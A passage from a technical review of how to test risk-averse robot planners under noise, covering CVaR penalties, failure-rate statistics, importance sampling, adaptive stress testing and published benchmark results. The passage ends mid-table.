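Another remedy is to rank action sequences by their worst predicted rollouts. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm that inserts a box into a slot with 8.75 millimetres of clearance on each side. The camera's initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 millimetres in each direction.

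Their planner keeps 16 guesses about the slot and predicts one rollout of each candidate sequence for each guess. All 64 candidates face the same 16 guesses, which limits the role of luck in the ranking. The score of a candidate, where lower is better, is

average cost + 0.5 × CVaR(cost) + 250 × max(0, CVaR(−M))

Here M is the safety margin, the smallest amount by which the rollout stays within its limits on clearance and force. It is negative if the rollout breaks a limit. The last term applies only when the average margin over the worst fraction of the 16 rollouts is negative.

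Enwerem and colleagues prove that if the exact CVaR of −M over the worst 5% is zero or less, the probability of staying within the limits is at least 95%. The CVaR condition is therefore at least as strict as a chance constraint at the same level. This guarantee covers only one planned stretch of 0.6 seconds. The paper's bound falls by 5 percentage points with each decision, so it reaches zero after 20 decisions, or one second of motion. The actual planner has no such guarantee, because it estimates the CVaR from a limited number of samples and uses a penalty instead of a strict constraint.

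They tested three levels of risk aversion and a chance-constrained planner, with 11 trials for each setting:

| Planner | Successful insertions | Trials with outside contact | Largest contact force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 50% | 55% | 27% | 1,118 N |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 73% | 0% | 0 N |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 82% | 0% | 0 N |
| Chance-constrained | 50% | 0% | 1 N |

The trend favours greater risk aversion, but 82% and 55% correspond to nine and six successes in 11 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 50% for the chance-constrained planner can't come from 11 trials, since five successes would be 45% and six would be 55%. The largest force indicates only a severe simulated collision, because Enwerem and colleagues did not calibrate the contacts against real measurements.

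The comparison provides little evidence about whether CVaR is better than a chance constraint. The chance-constrained planner uses only the average of its 16 guesses about the slot and never calculates a probability of failure. It may have done worse because it did not account for the spread of the guesses, and a planner that computed a real chance constraint from all 16 might have done as well as the CVaR planner. Enwerem and colleagues acknowledge that they compared complete controllers and did not isolate the effect of CVaR.

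Sixteen rollouts are also very few for measuring a worst case. The worst 5% of 16 is less than one rollout, so the planner rounds up and uses the single worst. If a sequence fails with a probability of 2%, there is only a 28% chance that the failure appears in any of the 16 rollouts, and CVaR can give more weight only to failures that appear. Even with so few rollouts, a decision took about 1.2 seconds on one processor core, 24 times the 50 milliseconds available.

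The uncertainty in this task also differs from injected noise because it is epistemic. The slot stays in the same place throughout a run, and the planner can learn more about it from the camera.

### Unpredictable is not the same as dangerous

The main objection to penalising variance is that it measures how unpredictable an outcome is, not how harmful. A variance penalty discourages the unpredictable swinging of a loose cable on a robot's arm, which may harm nobody, but ignores a slope that carries the robot towards a cliff at a perfectly predictable speed. It also treats a gust that pushes the robot away from the edge the same as one that pushes it over.

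Vlastelica and colleagues considered measuring uncertainty in the cost instead, which would ignore the cable if its movement didn't affect the task. They decided against it because the measurement would become useless whenever the task changed. This reason is weak for a noise test with a fixed task. However, the variance of the cost also penalises unexpectedly good outcomes. CVaR penalises neither these outcomes nor irrelevant cable movement, if the cost reflects the real harm.

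Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, a single-author workshop paper, reports a case in which penalising uncertainty seems to have made a robot less safe. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in an arena of 10 by 10 metres with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It could not observe the whole scene and measured distances with 32 lidar beams. The planner tried 50 action sequences, looked ten steps ahead and chose the one with the lowest value of

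distance to the goal + small effort cost + λ × risk term

Wang compared four risk terms: the disagreement among learned models, the shortest predicted distance to an obstacle, the predicted time until an obstacle came too close, and the output of a small network trained on past collisions. Each condition had 200 episodes with the same layouts.

| Risk term | Collisions at λ = 0 | Collisions at λ = 1 | Collisions at λ = 5 |
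|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Shortest obstacle distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Wang explains the increase by comparing the models' disagreement with closeness to obstacles. The correlation was only 0.11 overall and slightly negative near moving obstacles. Once the robot had seen a moving obstacle, the obstacle's path was easy to predict, so the models agreed near it. They disagreed more in open areas with little data. A planner that avoided disagreement could therefore leave safe open space for a narrow gap between obstacles.

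The increase is less certain than the explanation suggests, because it amounts to 16 more collisions in 200 episodes and Wang reports no statistical test. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. A test that accounted for the matching layouts might give a clearer answer. Still, the penalty brought no visible benefit, and the fall from 26% to 1% is far too large to be chance. The starting rate of 26% matches none of the four models that Wang tested elsewhere in the paper, whose collision rates ranged from 12% to 38%.

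The comparison also gave the risk terms very different information. Without a risk term, the planner's cost doesn't account for obstacles. The distance term uses a map of their current positions, so adding it is ordinary obstacle avoidance and should improve results a lot. The disagreement term adds no information about those positions. The study therefore shows that disagreement cannot replace a description of the hazard, but not whether it would help a planner that already has one. RAZER had one in BridgeMaze, where its cost included a penalty for falling.

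The low collision rate may also have come with fewer runs that reached the goal. Wang warns that too strong a penalty keeps the robot from reaching its goal, but the comparison reports only collisions, so a robot that stopped far from every obstacle until time ran out would get a perfect score.

Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot cannot observe everything and the cost jumps, as it does in a collision. According to the paper, uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics. All the comparisons of risk terms used lidar-based measurements, and two of the successful terms need sensors and thresholds chosen for the environment.

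Wang's penalty also applied to a different kind of uncertainty from RAZER's. It penalized disagreement between models, which is epistemic uncertainty and which RAZER rewards during exploration. RAZER's variance penalty applies to aleatoric uncertainty, such as the wind on a bridge. A failure of the disagreement penalty is therefore not direct evidence against the variance penalty, although the same objection applies to both.

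Wang suggests checking a risk measure against actual outcomes before giving it to a planner. The check uses the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous state gets a higher risk value than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure would score 1. Model disagreement scored 0.60, below Wang's minimum of 0.65, while the learned collision predictor scored 0.97. In a test with injected noise, the experimenter can collect the data for this check by running a reference controller on both routes and recording the planner's risk estimate before each failure.

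## Counting failures and ruling out other explanations

### What to record

Each run of a noise test ends in one of three ways: the robot completes the task safely, fails, or runs out of time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually does. Completions need their own count because a robot that stands still can satisfy every safety property, such as never dropping anything, without satisfying any liveness property, such as finishing the task.

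| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Failure rate | Share of runs with at least one failure |
| Severity | How far the robot passed the limit |
| CVaR of return | Average return over the worst 10% of runs |
| Completion | Share of runs that reach the goal in time without a failure |
| Route | Share of runs on each route, and share of time spent in the noise |

Severity is simplest to record as a margin, the distance left before the limit. If the limit on a robot's lean is 0.2 radians, a lean of 0.15 has a margin of 0.05 and a lean of 0.3 has a margin of −0.1. The smallest margin in each run shows how far a failed run went past the limit, or how close any other run came to it. Margins in different units need separate columns, because in a combined score the quantity with the largest numbers dominates.

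Average return is a poor substitute for these measures. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, compared four kinds of risk-averse policy, including their own, EVAC. HalfCheetah risked a random penalty in the score whenever it ran faster than 2.5, and Walker2D whenever it leaned more than 0.2 radians. These are some of their results:

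| Task | Policy | Time steps beyond the limit | Average excess | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RAAC-DDPG | 17% | 0.32 | 638 |
| HalfCheetah | RAAC-TD3 | 41% | 0.52 | 837 |
| HalfCheetah | D-SAC | 27% | 0.33 | 1,522 |
| HalfCheetah | EVAC | 3% | 0.11 | 1,502 |
| Walker2D | D-SAC | 20% | 0.17 | 588 |
| Walker2D | EVAC | 3% | 0.41 | 173 |

On HalfCheetah, RAAC-TD3 had a higher return than RAAC-DDPG but broke the speed limit more than twice as often. D-SAC and EVAC had almost the same return, but D-SAC spent nine times as much of its time above the limit. Each result averages only five trained policies with one run each, and the returns varied so much that the difference in return between RAAC-TD3 and RAAC-DDPG could be chance.

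The Walker2D rows show why severity and completion matter. EVAC rarely leaned too far, but when it did, it passed the limit by more than twice as much as D-SAC. Its return was also very low. A walker that takes a few steps and then topples would produce this pattern. The comparison doesn't include run length, which would show whether this happened.

The failure percentage counts time steps, so 3% could mean that a few runs failed for a long time or that every run failed briefly. The paper's formula calculates CVaR from each policy's own prediction of its return. A test should instead use the returns the robot actually earned, because a policy with poor predictions could otherwise look safe.

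The number of steps in a run can give a first indication of the robot's route. Somavaji NS and colleagues placed a large hazard on the straight line between a simulated robot and its goal. The EVAC policy stayed out of the hazard and took 254 steps on average, while the other three policies took 198 to 220 steps and spent 11% to 18% of those steps inside it. The extra steps suggest a detour, but a slower robot on the same path would also need more steps, so recording the path is better.

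### How many runs a test needs

A failure rate from a limited number of runs is only an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For an observed share p in n runs, its ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. On the three bridges, the planner that averages cost succeeded in 29 of 50 runs, which gives an interval of 44% to 71%. The planner that also penalises unpredictability succeeded in 48 of 50, which gives 87% to 99%. The intervals are far apart, so 50 runs were enough to separate these two planners. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would put the upper end for 48 successes at 101%.

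Smaller differences in failure rate take many more runs to detect. An experimenter needs about 200 runs per planner for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 10%, and about 430 per planner for 10% and 5%.

A planner can complete a test without failing even if its true failure rate is above zero. If that rate is q, the probability of no failures in 100 runs is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which is still 5% when q is 2.95%. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. To support a claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, an experimenter would therefore need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

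CVaR needs more runs than an average because it uses only a fraction of them. The worst 10% of 50 runs is five runs. Take the earlier short route, which returns 10 if the robot gets through and −10 if it falls, and suppose that it falls in 2% of runs. The true CVaR over the worst 10% is 6. In a test of 50 runs, the estimate depends on the number of falls:

| Falls in 50 runs | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
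|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 6 |
| 2 or more | 26% | 2 or less |

More than a third of such tests would make the short route look completely safe.

### Repeated noise and repeated training

When a planner uses a fixed model, its results vary between runs mainly because the noise differs. Results from a policy or a learned model also depend on training, which starts from random numbers and may go well or badly. Running one trained controller many times with new noise shows how reliable that controller is, but measuring the reliability of the method requires repeating the training too.

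Suppose an experimenter trains a planner's model five times and tests each version in 50 noisy runs. Four versions never fail, and the fifth fails in half its runs. Treating all 250 runs as independent gives a failure rate of 10% and a Wilson interval of 7% to 14%. None of the five versions has a failure rate in that range, and a sixth could easily be as bad as the fifth. The experimenter has 250 noise draws but only five examples of what training produces, so the results should include each version's failure rate.

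The trading experiment in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* repeats both evaluation and training. It uses 10,000 simulated runs to evaluate a trained policy and reports the average and spread over five training seeds. The worst 20% contains 2,000 runs, which is enough to estimate CVaR precisely. Five seeds are enough to detect unstable training but too few to measure how often it goes wrong.

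### Why the planners should face the same noise

If each planner gets its own random gusts, one of them may happen to get weaker gusts than the others. The experimenter can prevent this by saving a set of noise sequences and running every planner once on each.

The same failure counts can be much stronger evidence when both planners face the same noise sequences. Suppose that planner A fails in 20 of 100 runs and planner B in 12. If every run had separate noise, equally good planners would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time. Now suppose that both planners faced the same 100 sequences and that B failed only where A also failed. Their outcomes then differed on eight sequences, and B did better on all eight. If the planners were equally likely to do better on each of these, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

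*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the same practice in aviation, where engineers generate encounters between aircraft with one collision-avoidance system and replay them with another. In a robot simulator, the program should draw the noise at every time step, even when the robot is outside the noisy region, and discard what it does not need. Otherwise, two robots that enter the region at different times will receive different gusts at the same time step.

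The comparison is still fair when the planners choose different routes, but the benefit shrinks because their outcomes are less closely related. For example, the same gust can hit one robot on the bridge while the other is on safe ground.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Counting becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call direct sampling inefficient and inaccurate in this situation. To estimate a failure probability μ with a standard error of 10% of its value, an experimenter needs about 100/μ runs. If one run in 1,000 fails, that is about 100,000 runs.

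Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous disturbances more common and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability density of a disturbance x under the stated noise, and let q(x) be its density under the noise that the experimenter uses instead. The estimate from n runs is

(1/n) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

where I(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. A failure that the new noise makes 100 times more likely counts as only a hundredth of a failure.

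In the first ledge example, a robot 3 centimetres from the edge falls in about one run in 740 when normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre shifts it sideways. If the experimenter changes the mean of the noise from zero to 3 centimetres towards the edge, the robot falls in half the runs, and each fall gets the weight

p(x) / q(x) = exp(4.5 − 3x)

Suppose that ten runs have shifts of 1.4, 2.1, 2.5, 2.8, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.6 centimetres. The first five runs do not fail and add nothing. The other five contribute as follows:

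| Shift | Weight |
|---|---|
| 3.1 cm | 0.00823 |
| 3.3 cm | 0.00452 |
| 3.6 cm | 0.00184 |
| 4.0 cm | 0.00055 |
| 4.6 cm | 0.00009 |

The weights add up to 0.0152, and dividing by ten gives 0.0015, or one fall in about 660 runs. Ten runs would not usually give an estimate so close to the true value. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 340 runs with this method and 74,000 with direct counting.

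The estimate can be badly wrong if the new noise rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the path has a drop 3 centimetres away on each side, which doubles the true probability of a fall. Noise centred on the right-hand edge would produce a fall to the left about once in a billion runs. The experimenter would see only falls to the right and report half the true probability, and the apparent standard error would not show the problem. Reijsbergen notes in a thesis on highly reliable systems that an unsuitable choice of noise can even give the estimate infinite variance. Here, the experimenter can account for falls on both sides by pushing half the runs to the left and half to the right, and computing q(x) from that mixture.

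Long runs are also a problem, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its random draws. If a run has 500 independent normal draws and the experimenter increases the standard deviation of each by only 10%, the weights become so uneven that, by a common rule of thumb, about 2,000 runs carry as much information as one unweighted run. Changing a few quantities that matter, such as the average wind during a crossing, is therefore better.

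Corso, Moss and colleagues describe two ways to find suitable disturbances automatically. One is the cross-entropy method, which planners also use to search for actions. Here it starts with a noise distribution close to the original, finds the runs that come closest to failure and moves the distribution towards the disturbances in those runs, taking the weights into account.

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. The experimenter keeps the 10% of runs that came closest to the edge, copies them with small random changes to their noise, and again keeps the closest 10%. Each altered copy must still get within the distance already reached. If the robot falls after four such steps, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Each step needs many simulations, but far fewer than direct counting would.

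A statistical model can help choose which simulations to run when each one takes a lot of computation. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) repeatedly fit such a model to the results so far and use it to predict which conditions lead to failure.

### Searching for a disturbance that causes failure

A worst-case search looks for disturbances that make the robot fail. Finding one proves that the robot can fail but does not measure how often it does.

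In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed for aircraft, the aim is to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A learning algorithm controls the noise and receives a reward:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability density of the chosen disturbance
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without a failure, minus the distance by which the system missed failing

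The final reward first steers the search towards failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the search then favours failures that need less unusual noise. The algorithm can choose the random seeds, so it does not need access to the simulator's internal state.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found failures in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. In a separate comparison, they gave the search and direct random sampling equal computing time. The search found more failures as that time increased, while random sampling found none.

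The 18% figure is not a failure rate, because the encounters started in positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision and the search then looked for the worst pilot behaviour it could find. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so they were not proved safe. Some of the failures it found were even less likely in reality than in the model, because they involved sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft and the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots less likely to do this.

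The most likely failing sequence may also look nothing like ordinary noise. The earlier 4 kg robot spends one second passing 3 centimetres from a ledge, with a new random force of standard deviation 2.8 N every 2 milliseconds. Without corrections, it ends up over the edge in 5% of runs. The most likely sequence that takes it there is a smooth push towards the edge that starts at about 0.36 N and fades to zero. Random noise almost never produces this push. The falls come instead from a vast number of irregular sequences that have the same overall effect.

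The result also depends on the search method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by the tree search used in earlier work. A "most likely" failure is therefore only the most likely one the search has found.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing tends to produce unavoidable failures and to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. Unavoidable failures are of little use in a test of caution, because if a push would knock the robot over on either route, the planner's choice of route doesn't affect whether it falls.

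Searching for noise that makes one planner fail but not the other can find more useful cases. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues did this with ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS. Among 2,700 encounters, they found 10 in which they could make only ACAS X fail and 22 in which they could make only TCAS fail. This agrees with other studies that found ACAS X safer, but the counts depend on how well the search worked in each direction. For robots, the same method could find gusts that topple a risk-neutral planner but not a risk-averse one. Replaying those gusts would show whether the risk-averse planner took another route or recovered better.

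### Separating route choice from recovery

Two planners can have similar failure rates for different reasons. In this invented example, planners B and C both fall much less often than A:

| Planner | Runs on the short route | Falls on the short route | Falls on the safe route | Falls overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 2% | 36.2% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 2% | 9.6% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 2% | 9.2% |

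Planner B usually avoids the dangerous route, while C usually takes it and recovers well. To get a planner's overall fall rate, multiply its fall rate on each route by the share of its runs on that route, then add the results. For B, this is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2% = 9.6%.

As before, the experimenter should measure these fall rates with one route closed. A planner free to choose might take the short route only when it starts in a good position, which would make its falls there unusually rare.

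### Five checks

A planner's route alone does not show why the planner chose it. The planner may always favor one side, avoid any noise, or be too cautious to finish. The following checks use a noise level at which the short route is dangerous but still has the better average return, so a risk-neutral planner would take it.

| Check | Planner that avoids danger | Planner that does not |
|---|---|---|
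| Run without noise | Takes the short route | Makes the same choice with and without noise |
| Move the noise to the other route | Changes to the route that is now safer | Keeps its old route |
| Put equal noise where it can do no harm | Accepts the noise if the route is shorter | Makes a detour around harmless noise |
| Remove the risk term at equal computing budget | Returns to the dangerous route and fails more often | Chooses the same route as before |
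| Increase the risk weight in steps | Has fewer failures and still completes the task | Has fewer failures only because it completes fewer runs |

For the run without noise, the experimenter has to remove the noise from the planner's model as well as from the simulator, because a planner that still expects wind will make the detour even when there is none. A learned model needs new training data from the calm simulator. The experimenter can also remove the noise from only one of the two. A planner that avoids danger should take the safe route when only its model has noise, and the short route, with occasional falls, when only the simulator does. If its initial choice follows the noise in the simulator, the planner is probably getting information about the noise from something other than its model.

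The noise should be moved so that the short route is calm and the long one is windy. A planner that took the long route because of a bias in its search, or because its motors steer better in one direction, will still take it and go into the wind. The failure rate on the long route has to rise enough to matter, so if that route has high walls, they would need an opening. A learned model again needs new data, because otherwise the planner will avoid the place where the wind used to be.

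To make the noise harmless, the experimenter can keep the wind on the bridge but replace the lava with a wide floor at the same height. The cube may drift, but it cannot fall, so the short route is better. A planner that considers the harm should take it, while one that penalises all unpredictable motion, as RAZER does, may still make the detour. Adding walls to the bridge would be a weaker check, because walls also make the cube's position more predictable, and a planner that penalises unpredictability might accept the bridge for that reason.

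The experimenter should test the planner with and without its risk term, keeping the model, number of candidate sequences, number of predicted rollouts and planning time the same, because extra rollouts alone can make a planner look more cautious. If the risk term takes extra time to compute, the experimenter should run one comparison with equal rollouts and another with equal time.

In the HalfCheetah task with random penalties, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* compares the learning algorithm TD3 with and without a risk term. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the risk term raised CVaR over the worst 20% from 76 to 93 and the average from 82 to 98. The higher average suggests that the risk term also helped the policy learn.

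With Hopper policies trained from recorded data, the risk term lowered the average from 68 to 54 and CVaR from 57 to 43. It worsened the bad outcomes it was meant to improve, although the results varied a lot across the five training seeds. The paper suggests that the policy had too little data on bad outcomes to estimate them well.

A test has to increase the risk weight and compare the results to show whether caution is turning into inactivity. Suppose a robot falls in 40 of 200 runs and completes the task in 150. If a higher weight gives 10 falls and 180 completions, the robot has found a safer way to do the task. If it gives 10 falls and 60 completions, the fall count is just as low, but the robot ran out of time in the other 130 runs.

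The portfolio experiment in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* shows why it is useful to test several levels of caution, although it concerns finance instead of robots. As the weight on the worst 20% of outcomes rose from 0 to 0.8, CVaR on the training data improved from 7 to 29 and the average fell from 94 to 80. At a weight of 1, CVaR dropped back to 23, with a standard deviation of 48 across training seeds. An experimenter who tried only a weight of 1 would have missed the better result at 0.8 and might have attributed the effects of unstable training to caution.

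After a sweep, the experimenter should test the chosen weight again with new noise sequences, because the best of several scores is usually partly due to luck.

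## What noisy benchmarks have found in walking robots and robot arms

Researchers have tested simulated robots with random wind, faulty motors and errors in every command. Most of their results concern how well the robots recovered from these disturbances, because a robot usually had only one way to do its task and so couldn't choose a safer one.

### Falling in a slowly changing wind

In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes expose the Hopper and Walker2D robots to a wind along their direction of travel. The limit on the wind's force is 2.5 or 5 newtons for the hopper and 7 or 12 newtons for the walker. At each step, the force changes by a random amount of up to a tenth of its limit, in either direction.

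The robot cannot escape this wind, which is more like a long push than a series of gusts. Starting from zero, the force takes about 300 steps on average to reach its limit in one direction or the other. If the program updates the force once per control step, that is 2.4 seconds of an eight-second Hopper run.

Rigter and colleagues trained policies entirely from recorded data, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Their method, 1R2R, learns several models of the robot and the wind from the recordings, then trains a policy on runs that these models predict. At each predicted step, it draws ten possible next states and favours the worse ones, for example by picking at random from the worst five. Bad outcomes therefore occur more often in training than the models predict.

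The main score is the average return over the worst two of 20 test runs. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the average return of an expert trained in the same wind. These are the results for policies trained on recordings of a robot that was still learning:

| Test | Worst tenth of runs, with and without the risk term | All runs, with and without the risk term |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, up to 2.5 N | 43.9 and 33.6 | 83.6 and 64.5 |
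| Hopper, up to 5 N | 51.4 and 30.5 | 114.3 and 48.4 |
| Walker2D, up to 7 N | 30.1 and 29.7 | 53.9 and 57.4 |
| Walker2D, up to 12 N | 46.0 and 30.9 | 84.1 and 75.4 |

The study had 12 such tests, with three kinds of recordings. In three tests, training without the risk term broke down. In eight of the other nine, the risk term improved the worst tenth of runs. It also improved the average in eight of the nine, which risk aversion alone should not do. The risk term probably helped mainly by keeping the policy close to situations that the recordings covered, where the models were accurate. This is one of the method's two purposes; the other is avoiding random hazards. Only the walker in the 7 N wind showed the expected trade-off, and the differences in that test were smaller than the variation between training runs.

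The same method clearly avoided risk in a task with a safer alternative, although the task was financial. An agent had to exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline while the rate changed randomly. Waiting could bring a better rate, but exchanging early or gradually limited the possible loss. The risk term raised the score for the worst tenth of runs from 31.4 to 64.0 and lowered the average from 99.7 to 78.8. A version with only one learned model, which could not detect disagreement between models, scored almost the same (61.3 and 80.1). The agent was therefore mainly avoiding the randomness of the exchange rate rather than gaps in its data.

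In the wind, methods that aim only for a high average often did better than 1R2R in their worst runs. One of them had the highest score for the worst tenth of runs in eight of the 12 tests. The gap was largest for recordings that mixed mediocre and expert walkers in the 12 N wind, where the risk-neutral method TD3+BC scored 60.2 and 1R2R scored 10.8. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that 1R2R is less suited to mixed recordings. They also chose the best of six settings of 1R2R for each test, while TD3+BC used one fixed setting, so the comparison if anything favours 1R2R. A method that controls the robot well can apparently improve its worst runs without being averse to risk.

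Rigter and colleagues also warn against relying on deterministic benchmarks. IQL, another risk-neutral method, scored 94.7 with the hopper in still air and −0.5 in the 2.5 N wind, trained both times on recordings of a robot that was still learning. The two versions also differ in their recordings and experts, but a drop this large still supports the warning. Their claim that IQL does very poorly in all the random tasks is too strong, because with mixed recordings it had the best worst-tenth score of any method for the hopper in the same wind.

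These scores do not show how often the robots fell. The hopper's score of 51.4 in the stronger wind corresponds to about 1,050 points, which a hopper could earn by moving at 2 metres per second and falling after 350 steps. It would earn about 1,000 points by standing almost still for the whole run. A repeat of the test should record falls and speed separately to distinguish these cases.

These tests and their learning methods date from 2023 or earlier. The newer HalfCheetah tests include a calm part of the track, but their noise affects only the score.

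### Keeping a pole upright

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) tests whether policies designed to be robust cope better with disturbances than ordinary policies do. It uses safe-control-gym, a set of simulated tasks with built-in disturbances. In the main task, a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright.

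They compared two ordinary learning methods, PPO and SAC, with two that train against an opponent, RARL and RAP. In RARL, a second learner disturbs the cart-pole to make the policy fail. RAP uses a group of such opponents. In the main tests, they disturbed the controller's observations, changed the force on the cart or tapped the top of the pole. The disturbances were white noise (a new random value at every step), a sudden lasting change, a brief impulse and two repeating waves.

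No method was best in every test, and with white noise the differences were small. RAP did best with noise in the commands, and PPO did best with strong noise in the observations. All four methods did poorly with random taps, and training against opponents was not significantly better than PPO. When Glossop and colleagues replayed the runs with a sawtooth wave, RAP and RARL failed more often than PPO and SAC.

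Only the white noise is random, and every test run started from the same state. If a policy always responds to the same observation with the same action, its 25 test runs with a fixed wave or impulse are identical.

Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO and RAP with white noise, which generally made them worse. The best results nearly always came from training without noise, even when the tests were noisy. Training PPO for up to twice as long did not change this.

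A different kind of variation in training worked much better. In domain randomisation, the policy practises on many versions of the robot with different physical properties, here the length of the pole and the masses of the pole and cart. The supplement reports these average errors for PPO, where lower is better:

| Test | No variation in training | Narrow range | Medium range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
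| No disturbance | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Length and masses 1.5 times normal | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Noise in observations and commands | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Training the cart-pole policy under a wide range of conditions reduced its error under taps by more than 90%, although it had not trained with taps. The study's main conclusion was that robust methods were not consistently much better than ordinary ones, so someone who read only that conclusion would miss this large benefit. The benefit did not carry over to a harder task in which a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, had to follow a circle. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the range of variation is difficult to tune for complex tasks.

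The supplement also includes two policies, WCPG and RAAC, that maximise CVaR. On the cart-pole, WCPG was about as robust as the policies trained against opponents, and better under strong taps, while RAAC did not learn to balance reliably. On the quadrotor, RAAC did better than WCPG. These results are weak evidence about risk aversion because neither policy trained with the disturbances. Only the random starting positions and the policy's own exploration made some training runs worse than others, so neither policy could learn which actions a tap would make dangerous.

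The cart-pole task would be a poor test of avoidance even with noise in training. The policy has to hold one posture in one place, so it has no safer way to succeed. The score also depends little on how bad a failure is. Each step earns a reward of exp(−cost), where the cost grows with effort and the squared distance from the goal. A cost of 3 earns 0.05 and a cost of 6 earns 0.002, so a policy already far from the goal loses almost no reward if its cost rises much further.

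The final score is the average score per step over the length of the run. If a run ends when the pole falls, a policy that balances well for 50 steps before falling can score nearly as well as one that balances for all 250. The published scores drop steeply once a policy can no longer stabilise the cart-pole, so quick failures show up in them, but they cannot replace a count of falls.

Later work is more favourable to training with disturbances. The monkey-bar humanoid of 2026 trained with many random disturbances and did well on hardware, although that study did not isolate the effect of the disturbances.

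### Motors that are too weak or too strong

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, gave simulated robots faulty motors. They multiplied each joint's command by

1 + δ

where δ lies between −0.3 and 0.3 for the Hopper and HalfCheetah and between −0.5 and 0.5 for the four-legged Ant. With δ = −0.3, a motor receives only 70% of its intended command. Each joint has its own δ, which stays the same for the whole run. This makes the fault more like an unknown physical property than a gust.

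The researchers drew some faults at random. They also looked for worst-case faults with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and varies the most damaging faults found so far. They compared three methods that learn from recordings of an expert with three that practise in the simulator. The table gives the average return over each group of three methods, with 1,000 runs for each method and condition:

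| Robot | Training | No fault | Random faults | Worst-case fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Recordings | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Practice | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Recordings | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Practice | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Recordings | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Practice | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that policies trained from recordings are more vulnerable to faults than policies trained through practice. The difference was modest with random faults, where policies trained from recordings kept 64% to 72% of their normal return and those trained through practice kept 67% to 83%. With the worst-case fault, HalfCheetah kept 6% of its return after training from recordings and 58% after practice, while Hopper lost about 85% after either kind of training.

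The averages also hide large differences between runs. Without faults, the Hopper policy from TD3+BC had an average return of 3,597 with a standard deviation of 93. With random faults, the average fell to 2,027 and the standard deviation rose to 1,394. If half of all faults were harmless and the other half were as bad as the worst case, the average would be about 2,010 and the standard deviation about 1,590. The measured values are close to these, so some faults probably left the hopper's gait almost intact while others made it fall early. Counting the falls for each fault would show whether this happened.

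Policies trained on recordings of less skilled robots often coped better with the worst-case fault. Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of situations in those recordings. For HalfCheetah, speed is another possible explanation, because most of its return comes from running fast:

| HalfCheetah training | Return without a fault | Share kept under the worst-case fault |
|---|---|---|
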